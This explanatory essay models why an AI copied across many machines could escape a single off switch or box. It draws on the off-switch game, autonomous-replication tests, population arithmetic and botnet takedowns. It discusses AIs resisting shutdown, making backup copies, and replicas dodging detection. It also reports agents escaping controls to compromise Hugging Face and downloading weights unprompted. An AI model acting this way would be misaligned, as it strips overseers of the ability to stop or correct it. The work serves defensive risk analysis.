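# Why an AI copied across many machines could not be stopped by one off switch or one box

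## What do an off switch and a box do, and what do they assume?

In discussions of AI safety, an off switch is any single action an operator can take to stop an AI from running, such as cutting the power to a computer or closing an online service. A box is a computing environment meant to keep an AI from reaching or affecting anything outside it. The idea of an off switch dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke in a radio address of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, quotes this address.

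An off switch and a box both suit an AI that runs in known places under one operator. They work less well against an AI that has working copies on many machines with different owners. People could put the copies there, or the AI could in principle do it through autonomous replication, which means setting up further working copies of itself on other machines without human help. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI that kept itself going this way outside a test. The danger therefore remains a projection, though researchers have tested parts of it in experiments.

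### What there is to copy

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant over the internet. The assistant runs on a trained model, which is essentially a file of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference, and it happens every time a customer asks the assistant something.

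A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To repair a customer's program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it take actions. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two work together. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out the next action, and the scaffold carries it out, for instance by running a command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The scaffold then adds the result to the model's input for the next step, and the process repeats.

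The parts can be in different places, and their locations determine who can stop each one. A customer's laptop can run the scaffold while the weights stay in the company's data centre. The two exchange messages through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

A copy of an AI can be running on one or more machines, or it can be stored as saved weights and scaffold, which do nothing until something starts them. Having many running copies does not by itself defeat an off switch. A popular service runs many copies at once because the company loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, but all of them stop when the company closes the service.

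Even this easy case needs more than one button. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, notes that strong AI systems run across multiple computers and can't be stopped by pulling a single plug, so companies are building layers of defence. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, has a product named "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. These off switches act only on computers and accounts that the operator already manages.

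### The conditions behind a single mechanism

Shutting down the coding assistant's service works because the company knows where every copy is running, it has authority over each of those machines, and nobody starts copies elsewhere faster than the company stops them. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two still hold.

A company might have the right to shut down a copy on its own network but not know the copy is there. Or it might know which server in another country hosts a copy but have no power over that server, so it would have to persuade the owner, the hosting firm or a court to act.

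One task Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents was to write a script that starts the agent again whenever its virtual machine restarts. With such a script, cutting the machine's power stops the agent only until the machine is turned back on. Whether a whole population of copies grows or shrinks depends on its doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double if nothing removes them, and on the removal rate, which is the chance per unit of time that someone finds and stops a given running copy.

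All of these failures also occur with other software. A worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, has no operator who can call it back. A botnet is a large set of hijacked computers that act together, and those computers belong to thousands of strangers. Because defenders have no single switch for either one, they use a takedown, a coordinated action to disable the whole worm or botnet.

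A box depends on similar conditions. It limits in advance what the copy inside it can reach, so it only helps if every copy is in a box that someone maintains.

A useful AI also needs some opening in the box. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an AI with about the narrowest opening imaginable, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They analysed various methods of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The coding assistant needs a much wider opening, because customers pay for it to run commands and change files.

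Such openings have already caused a box to fail. Scribner reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before that breach. The incident was not a case of a population of copies that OpenAI could no longer stop.

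### Accepting the switch and reaching every copy

Much of the academic work on off switches is about whether an AI would let a person press the switch. It might not, because an AI pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it once it is off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to have this reason to resist, only a goal and the ability to plan.

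Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the problem into a game with one human, one robot and one switch, which the robot is able to disable. The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. It aims to benefit the human and it moves first, with three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The human then lets it proceed, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

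A made-up example shows why waiting can be better for the robot than acting at once. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

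The paper's general formula for this gain is Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead. With a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about U that the robot lacks.

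The robot gains less by waiting as the human becomes less reliable. In the example above, if the human makes the wrong call 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no more than acting at once. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have access to an off switch. A robot that is certain about U has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too little uncertainty, which gives the robot less incentive to accept shutdown, and too much, which makes it defer so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

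In the game, the payoff is always 0 when the human presses the switch. The switch works by construction, and no second robot carries on with the plan elsewhere, which is the assumption that matters for an AI with many copies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend their model to stand in for richer situations with many humans and many machines, and they suggest that the robot could, at the extreme, represent all AI systems taken together. But this treats all those systems as one player with one switch, and separate machines with separate owners do not share a single switch.

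Whether an AI would resist shutdown is a separate question from whether it can be shut down. Cutting the power stops an AI that would resist, if it runs in one data centre and has not managed to interfere with the power supply. An AI that would accept shutdown still keeps running on any machine that never receives the order, or whose owner prefers to keep it running. This second case gets less attention than it deserves, I think partly because it can happen without a hostile AI.

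Whether an AI would obey a stop order also affects how hard it is to reach every copy. An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown has a reason to place copies out of reach, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions that AIs might make many backup variations of themselves in case humans deactivate some. If every copy checked for a stop order and obeyed it, reaching them all would mostly require broadcasting the order, but this would work only for copies whose weights and scaffold nobody had altered.

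### Three kinds of spread

Grey and Segerie argue that monitoring API calls or shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Whether they are right depends on what the AI copies.

In the first case, the weights leave the company because a thief takes them, an employee leaks them or an AI copies them out. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about one terabyte, which is a lot to move unnoticed but fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone runs the file on other hardware, closing the company's service doesn't affect that copy. Stopping it is then up to the machine's owner, the firm that hosts the machine, and authorities who can compel either of them. Grey and Segerie are right that API monitoring doesn't cover this case, since the copy no longer calls the company's API. Shutting down a server still stops the copies running on it.

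An agent can also spread without its weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew intense interest in early 2026, defines each agent by a few text files that hold its instructions and personality. These files total about 50 kilobytes, while the terabyte of weights is about twenty million times larger. If such an agent copies its files and accumulated notes to a rented server and starts the framework there, two agents with the same character are running. Both send every step of their work to a model that stays with its provider, so neither holds any weights. Agents that spread this way are called personality self-replicators.

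When an agent runs on a rented server and calls a provider's language model, the provider has an off switch because it can refuse the agent's requests. The hosting firm can also close the server. But the provider first has to recognise the requests, and from the outside the agent looks like any other program that calls a language model from a rented server. Even if the provider cuts off access, the agent can continue by switching to another provider or to a model on hardware that no provider controls, because its files work with more than one model. It may become less capable, and the new model may behave differently under the same instructions.

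The remaining kind of spread involves no action by an AI. Developers release some models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, and keep others closed, with access only through an API. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a basic choice in how to release a model. Open release has large benefits for research and access, and a downloaded file is only a stored copy. But nobody can recall the copies people have already saved, even if the developer deletes the download page. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

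Everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can switch off that copy, but no single switch turns off all the copies. Open weights also remove a step from the other kinds of spread, because an agent built on an open-weight model does not have to get weights out of a guarded data centre when copies are already widely available. The agent still needs hardware, a way to pay for it, and the skill to keep itself running.

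### From boxes to tests for replication

By 2023 language models could operate computers well enough for researchers to start measuring that skill. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the threat model of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to July 2023 and to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic's variant puts more weight on offence, and includes exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving humans.

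Kinniment and colleagues define an AI as having this ability to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and change it. They deliberately left out breaking out of a developer's control, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. An AI that could never escape a box by itself might still be able to do everything on the list once a person had taken its weights out.

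Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack against a consenting student, with a human overseer intercepting the emails. They chose tasks they judged easier than real replication, so failure was good evidence that an agent could not replicate, but success would have been much weaker evidence that it could. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers warned that this result could not rule out the ability to replicate in near-future systems.

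They ran the tests because a system's risks become much harder to bound once it can multiply outside human control. A developer can estimate what one agent might do in an afternoon, but it is harder to estimate what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, while they spend money on further copies and improve their own scaffolds. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

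## Why does stopping most copies not end the problem?

Stopping one running copy of an AI ends the AI's activity only if the other copies depend on that copy or can be stopped too, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They add that spreading a system over many machines doesn't make it inherently uncontrollable. Much depends on how many copies the defenders miss and whether they can remove copies faster than new ones appear. A few simple formulas help with both questions.

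The examples below use an imaginary population of 1,000 running copies. Each copy can set up others without help, and the population doubles every two days if nobody removes any. Nobody has observed such a population, and a real one might grow much more slowly or not at all.

### The chance of stopping every copy

Suppose defenders stop each copy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all n copies is then p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000. On average, n × (1 − p) = 10 copies survive.

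To have even a 50% chance of stopping all 1,000 copies, the defenders would need the chance of missing any given copy to be below about 1 in 1,400. For a 95% chance, it would have to be below about 1 in 19,500. The more copies there are, the lower this miss rate must be, so 10,000 copies would require one ten times lower.

The probability p also has to cover copies that nobody knows about. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running, and that no party can shut down as a whole. If a company's records list 900 of the 1,000 copies, shutting down every listed copy leaves 100 running.

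### Regrowth and removal

Ten survivors would matter much less if they stayed at ten. The time they need to restore the old population is

recovery time = doubling time × log2(1/s),

where s is the fraction that survived and log2 counts the doublings needed. After a 99% removal, s is 0.01 and the survivors need about 6.6 doublings, which take about 13 days. If the defenders had been ten times as thorough and left one copy, they would have gained less than another week.

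A single round of removals only delays the spread unless it gets every copy. To shrink the population, defenders have to keep removing copies faster than the copies multiply. A population that doubles every two days grows at a continuous rate of ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 new copies per copy per day. Removals have to exceed this rate, so the average copy must last less than 2.9 days. This means each copy must face at least a 29% chance each day that someone finds and stops it.

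At a removal rate of 0.25 per day, the number of copies would still grow, but its doubling time would lengthen from two days to about seven. At 0.5 per day, the expected number of copies would take about 45 days to fall from 1,000 to one, and the defenders would have to keep up that rate throughout.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that enterprises take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If defenders took 10 days to find half of the copies, and stopped each one as soon as they found it, they would remove only about 7% of the remaining copies each day. The population would then shrink only if copying alone took longer than 10 days to double it. Mandiant's figure isn't specific to AI, however, and an AI copy may be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder because it moves very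 large files and uses graphics chips heavily. The doubling time also can't be inferred directly from the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took in the paper's tests, because the agents didn't have to search for suitable machines.

### Acting while there are few copies

The growth calculations describe averages, which work well for a large population and badly for a small one. A single copy might be found before it has set up another, and then the whole problem is over. Carmona and Gandon (2020), in *Winter is coming*, give the standard formula for this kind of luck in the early spread of a disease. It comes from a birth-death model, in which each infection produces new ones at one constant rate and ends at another. For AI copies, the formula is

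chance that n copies all die out = (removal rate / copying rate)^n

if copying is faster than removal. If it isn't, they die out with certainty.

Suppose copies are removed at half the rate at which they are copied. The next event for any copy is then removal with probability 1/3 or copying with probability 2/3. Let q be the probability that a copy's line, meaning the copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out. Removal ends the line at once, while copying leaves two lines, which both die out with probability q². So q = 1/3 + (2/3) × q², which has the solutions 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct in this model. The line of a single copy therefore dies out half the time, but the lines of ten copies all die out with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

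In more detailed simulations, the chance that an infection dies out by luck falls just as quickly. *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate* simulated infections spreading from cell to cell. Once an infection had reached 5 to 10 cells, it almost never died out by chance unless the body cleared the virus extremely fast.

The simple model may still overstate how likely ten copies are to survive. It treats every copy alike, whereas in some diseases a few people cause most of the infections. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* includes this variation, and over 70% of its simulated outbreaks from a single case died out within 120 days, even though each case infected 2.12 others on average. The birth-death formula would give 1/2.12, or 47%. If most AI copies ended up on machines from which they couldn't spread,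 and a few on machines from which they could spread widely, small groups of copies would die out more often than the formula predicts.

Early action also matters because, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), authorities might still be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading further if only a limited group has its weights.

A more thorough takedown can decide whether the population ends if defenders keep removing copies afterwards, even though it delayed regrowth by less than a week in the regrowth calculation. Each of the 1,000 copies has probability p of being stopped in the takedown. If it survives, it has probability q of later dying out along with all its descendants. The chance that the whole population ends is therefore (p + (1 − p) × q)^1000. If defenders keep removing copies at half the copying rate after the takedown, q is 1/2. Stopping 99% of copies then ends the population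 in about 0.7% of cases, and stopping 99.9% ends it in about 61%.

### Simultaneous and staggered shutdowns

Suppose the 1,000 copies are split evenly between two countries, and each country can stop 99% of the copies on its territory. If both act on the same day, about ten copies survive.

Now suppose B acts a week after A. A's shutdown leaves 505 copies in total, which grow to about 5,700 during the week. If they spread evenly over both countries, B then stops 99% of the roughly 2,850 copies on its side. About 2,900 remain, nearly three times as many as at the start, even though each country was as effective as before. If the copies could not cross the border, only about 110 would remain. A staggered shutdown therefore works better when defenders can keep copies out of places they have already cleared.

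A partial shutdown has a similar weakness. If one hosting firm runs 60% of the copies and its off switch works perfectly, shutting down all of them, the other 40% still need less than three days to make up the loss.

Ending a shutdown too early can also undo it. Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) argue in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* that a short, extreme intervention against COVID-19 loses much of its value if cases can rise again for a long time afterwards. Defenders might have trouble knowing when to end a shutdown of AI copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that a surviving rogue AI would probably not reveal itself, while people would be strongly tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled.

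If defenders can't suppress copying for long, timing may help. Carmona and Gandon modelled a disease that spreads for 70% of the year and doesn't spread at all for the rest, with a fixed amount of control that was too small to eradicate it. When they applied the control throughout the transmission season, a newly introduced case led to a lasting epidemic 23% of the time on average. Concentrating the same effort in a short period that extended the quiet season reduced this to 17%. The finding applies to AI only if copying also has a quiet season to extend, such as the weeks after a major security update has closed off many machines. It also concerns new arrivals, so it is less informative about a population of copies that is already large.

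### Stored copies and automatic restarts

The formulas so far count only running copies. A stored copy uses no processing power and sends no messages, so a search for unusual activity will not find it. Defenders could stop every running copy and still face the same population later if stored copies are started.

That would require something to start a stored copy, such as a person, a scheduled task on the machine or a running copy elsewhere.

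Tuberculosis offers a useful parallel, because people can carry it for years in a latent form before they become infectious. The extinction formula in *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* covers both latent and infectious cases. Applied to AI, it says that a stored copy comes to nothing if someone deletes it first, or if it starts running and its line then dies out:

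chance that a stored copy comes to nothing = d/(d + a) + a/(d + a) × q,

where d is the rate at which people delete stored copies, a is the rate at which they start running, and q is again the chance that one running copy dies out. If deletion is three times as fast as starting and q is 1/2, the result is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8. A single stored copy is therefore unlikely to cause trouble. But with twenty of them, the chance that all come to nothing is (7/8)^20, about 7%.

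The formula also assumes that the removal rate stays constant. If defenders stop searching once the last running copy is gone, a stored copy that starts a year later will have a much better chance of spreading than earlier copies did.

Surviving copies of an open-weight model may not even need to store the weights. In some runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights to the new machine from Hugging Face without being prompted to. Shutting down running copies would leave that download page in place.

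Ordinary online services already recover from the loss of machines without AI. Many companies run their services with Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers. An operator sets how many instances of a program should be running, and Kubernetes continually checks that number against the actual one and replaces instances that fail. Unplugging a single server does little, because the replacements start on other servers. The operator can still end the service by setting the number to zero.

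*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed, as a company might do to save resources. The researchers check whether the agent responds by replicating itself. An agent that copied itself outside the group of machines the operator manages would no longer depend on the operator's record.

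A population of copies could in principle repair itself without a central record. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) sketches a "self-healing network" that keeps pieces of a model's weights on many machines. When defenders take some machines down, the others create new pieces elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that running a model this way across distant machines is difficult. Splitting a model up can also make it more fragile. If each running copy needs ten machines at once and has no spares, defenders who have a 10% chance of stopping each machine will stop about 65% of the copies. Spare pieces would fix this, but they need more machines.

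### Identical copies can fail together

The 0.004% figure depends heavily on each copy's fate being independent of the others. Suppose instead that all 1,000 copies share one fate, with a 99% chance that the defenders stop every copy and a 1% chance that they stop none. The average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance of a complete shutdown rises to 99%.

A more realistic case might lie between these extremes. If there is a 20% chance that one remedy works on every copy, and the defenders otherwise have to stop each copy separately, the chance of stopping them all is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99^1,000, or about 20%. That is several thousand times higher than if they had to stop every copy separately with no chance of a shared remedy.

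A single remedy could plausibly stop most copies because identical copies have identical flaws. An input that makes one copy shut itself down, or a bug in a shared scaffold, could disable them all. Ordinary software fails this way too. Grey and Segerie cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that stopped flights, surgeries and bank transactions and caused over $5 billion of damage. The fault was accidental, and it affected so many organisations because their machines ran the same software.

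Identical copies can also be harder to defend against, because if one evades a detector, others in similar surroundings will probably evade it too. And a remedy helps only if it reaches the copies. Moore, Shannon and colleagues note in *Internet Quarantine* that worms spread by exploiting the same weakness on many machines, yet people still had to find and repair each infected machine.

Copies of the same model may also be set up differently. The replicas in the experiments by Air and colleagues had different startup scripts, file locations and configuration formats, so a detector that looked for one particular layout would have missed some of them. All replicas of the same model would still have shared any flaw in its weights.

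### Patched machines and the supply of hosts

In the birth-death model, a copy can always find another machine. This assumption is too pessimistic if defenders fix the weakness that let a copy in, because the same method then no longer works on that machine.

Draief and Massoulie, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, studied worms and viruses that can't reinfect a cured machine. They found that a small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, a measure of how densely its machines are connected. If every machine can reach 20 others, the spectral radius is 20, so meeting this condition requires a cure rate more than 20 times the rate at which an infected machine infects any one neighbour. This applies the earlier condition, that removal must outpace copying, to a network. Patching improves the defenders'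 position over time because each repaired machine leaves fewer for the copies to use. But patching does little against an AI that rents its servers, because the AI can open an account with another firm.

Growth also slows when suitable machines run out. If the copies occupied 90% of the machines they could use before 99% of the copies were removed, they would need about 20 days to recover instead of 13, under the standard model of growth towards a limit. But this limit doesn't make the population disappear. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts that the number of AIs will level off and still compares the result to an endemic virus that is hard to shut down. A takedown can even restore fast growth if it removes copies from machines without repairing them.

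### Differences between copies

The formulas also treat all copies as equally easy to find. Suppose defenders can stop 99.9% of the 900 copies that are easy to find, but only 91% of the 100 that are harder to find. The first takedown still stops 99% overall, leaving about ten copies, but nine of those are the harder kind. If their descendants inherit whatever made them hard to find, most of the regrown population will be hard to find too, and a second takedown with the same success rates will leave about 82 survivors. They will need only a week to recover.

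Grey and Segerie expect this kind of selection among replicating AIs, with copies that are better at avoiding detection or earning money replacing the others. The effect depends on new copies inheriting what helped earlier ones survive. A copy can pass on a scaffold that hides it well, but not the luck of having an administrator who was on holiday.

Copies might improve by sharing knowledge as well as through selection. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI could combine what all its clones have learned, so one copy's experience of a takedown might help the rest. The copies would have to communicate, which would give defenders something to trace. They would also have to cooperate, which they might not do once their instructions or goals have diverged. Copying errors could also weaken the copies. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, later generations of replicas succeeded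 less often, though they also faced different targets.

The population could regrow even if the copies didn't cooperate. A single copy that ignores all the others can start a new population if it can copy itself faster than defenders remove its descendants. The lack of cooperation would still help defenders somewhat, because copies competing for the same machines would slow the population's growth and couldn't easily run a model in pieces across many hosts.

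## What do worms and botnets show about stopping software that has spread?

Defenders have been trying to remove self-spreading software from other people's computers since at least 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. They have halted a worm within hours and taken control of botnets with around a million machines. But some botnets returned within a year, and some infections persisted after their authors had lost interest in them.

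In most botnets, the operator sends commands to the infected machines through control servers. Defenders can seize those servers or clean the infected machines, and *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes the two approaches as complementary. Seizing the servers is usually faster, but by itself it leaves the program on the infected machines.

### WannaCry's accidental off switch

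WannaCry was a worm that encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody had registered that address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found it in the code and registered it for about $11 on the day of the outbreak, before he understood what the address did. From then on, any new copy that could reach the address stopped as soon as it started.

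Registering one web address stopped WannaCry on machines with thousands of different owners, because the copies were identical and all checked that address. Altered versions without the check appeared within days, and in August 2018 a WannaCry variant halted production at TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Registering the address didn't unlock any files or repair the flaw that had let the worm in, although Microsoft had published a fix two months before the outbreak. Somebody also had to keep the address online while attackers used botnets to try to knock it out.

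### Conficker, Gameover Zeus and Emotet

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Its copies generated a new list of web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet domains formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the operators could use them. The operators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over about 110 domain endings, including those of individual countries. To block these, the group needed help from domain registries around the world, and largely got it.

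The operators of the Conficker botnet lost control of most of the machines and eventually abandoned it, but Asghari, Ciere and Van Eeten found in *Post-mortem of a zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Some countries had set up national programmes to help people clean their computers, but according to Çetin and colleagues, the study found no clear effect from these programmes. Computer owners have little reason to look for an abandoned infection.

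The Gameover Zeus botnet, which stole banking details, had no central server. Its 500,000 to one million infected computers passed orders to one another. In June 2014, police from more than ten countries, together with companies and university researchers, fed the network false contact lists, so that the machines connected to a substitute server operating under a US court order. The lack of a central server did not prevent this, because the machines still needed a way to find each other, and defenders could use it too.

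About six weeks later, American authorities reported that nearly all the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server. But the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%, and a new version of the program had appeared. The man the United States charged with running the botnet lived in Russia, where American courts couldn't reach him.

Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. It had infected about 1.6 million computers in the nine months or so before January 2021, when authorities in eight countries seized its servers. They then used those servers to send the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April. The botnet still returned that November, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines they already controlled. By March 2022 the security company Lumen had counted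 about 130,000 newly infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier number. Emotet returned because its source code and people who could use it were still around, not because a few copies had survived the takedown.

### Kimwolf and PoeLLM

The Kimwolf botnet infects mostly Android TV boxes. Its operators use them to relay other people's internet traffic and to flood websites with requests until the sites fail. In December 2025, the security news site The Hacker News (2025) reported that XLab, a Chinese research group, estimated that at least 1.8 million devices were infected. XLab also saw unknown parties take down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times that month. The operators responded by publishing their control server's address through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, whose records no single company can delete.

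Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts two takedowns in December rather than three. On 3 February 2026 it found a version of Kimwolf with another backup route to its operators. It describes the new route as a direct response to those takedowns.

Other things hurt Kimwolf in the meantime. On 2 January the security firm Synthient published the weakness the botnet was using to spread. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a site that covers computer crime, this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its method and began competing for the same devices. In February the operators overwhelmed I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network with perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 devices, by trying to connect 700,000 infected devices to it. KrebsOnSecurity also reported that the operators had just lost more than 600,000 infected systems, a third of XLab's December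 count, through their own mistake.

On 19 March the United States, Canada and Germany jointly acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes seizures of domains and virtual servers, with help from some two dozen companies and other organisations. The operation aimed to cut the operators' communications and prevent further infections, not to clean the devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported. American prosecutors had charged him in April, and according to the statement carried by Alaska Native News (2026), the botnet had over a million devices.

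It is hard to tell how much the March operation achieved. Qrator's *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) reports that the largest botnet it saw had 13.5 million devices in the first quarter and 2.09 million in the second. This was the first decline in two years, and Qrator gives the operation as a possible reason. That same quarter, though, Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from DDoS attacks, blocked 805 that exceeded one terabit per second, more than six times as many as in the quarter before. Neither figure tracks Kimwolf, but together they suggest that breaking up some very large botnets didn't make very large attacks rarer.

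In August the French technology site Clubic reported that Kimwolf had returned. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, points out that the new version was already running in February, before the authorities seized anything. This timing is a good reason to doubt that the seizure hit everything, but it isn't evidence that the botnet recovered. Unit 42 found the new version six weeks before the operation, and the group of control servers it traced became visible between 18 December and 3 February. Its findings show that the operators had prepared for a takedown, but not how well those preparations worked.

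PoeLLM is smaller and more recent malware that uses other people's servers to produce cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) describes Lumen's investigation of it. Infected servers find their control server through a poem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The operators have changed the poem 11 times, each time to point to a new address. Lumen blocked traffic to and from the control servers, but when it published its report, 3 of the 12 were still active and the malware was still infecting new victims. Most of the affected machines appeared to run outdated versions of open-source AI services. The developers of one of the main targets had published a probable fix in April, before the malware began scanning broadly in May.

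### A trial of cleaning up Mirai

The study by Çetin and colleagues is unusually good evidence on cleaning machines, as opposed to seizing servers, because it has a comparison group. It concerns Mirai, malware that infects devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers. The researchers worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to one of three treatments.

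The provider quarantined 40 customers. They could visit only 41 approved websites, and trying to visit any other site took them to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Another 40 received advice by email and kept their normal connection. The provider told the other 43 nothing for 14 days, a limit the researchers set for ethical reasons.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
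|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

After two weeks, about 3 of the 40 quarantined customers still had an infection, compared with about 11 of the 43 who heard nothing. Quarantine therefore raised the share of customers who were free of infection by about 18 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its exact size is uncertain because the groups were small. Email had no measurable effect. When the researchers later interviewed 16 of the emailed customers, only 8 remembered getting the message.

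Most people in the comparison group got rid of Mirai without knowing they had it, probably because it ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. Among the provider's business customers, who may restart their equipment less often, only 58% of infections disappeared within 14 days without notification, and the median infection lasted more than eight days.

Restarting a device doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in. Çetin and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back on the internet. All but one were reinfected, the router in less than two minutes on average. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only 5 showed signs of reinfection over a later five-month period. The researchers could not find a satisfactory explanation for this low rate.

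Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection appeared for another 21 days, which makes the results fairly conservative. But the 92% covers only infections the provider knew about. The provider relied on an outside feed that listed roughly a tenth of the infected addresses in the researchers' own data each day. The researchers also expect less success against malware that survives a restart.

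Two weeks would also be slow against the hypothetical population of 1,000 AI copies, because one missed copy would become 128 in that time.

### What decided the outcomes

Defenders could act against control servers, but operators who stayed free could replace them. PoeLLM's operators did so by editing a poem. Kimwolf's operators had an alternative within weeks, while the authorities took far longer to organise their response. Unit 42 dates the first activity of Aisuru, an earlier botnet by the same operators, to August 2024, 19 months before the seizure.

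Part of that delay comes from getting legal authority. Hutchins didn't need permission to register a web address, but the March 2026 operation required court warrants, which covered domains registered in the United States. Unit 42 traced 22 servers in the Kimwolf network to Saint Petersburg, where American warrants have no force.

Most infected machines belong to people who don't know anything is wrong. In data covering more than two years, Çetin and colleagues found that over 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai were in consumer broadband networks. An internet provider can identify the customer, but it usually can't tell which device in the house is infected. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which can't clean an infected camera. Many still solved the problem because they also unplugged the camera or recorder. The provider pays for this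 help and risks losing customers over it. Five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group threatened to cancel their contracts.

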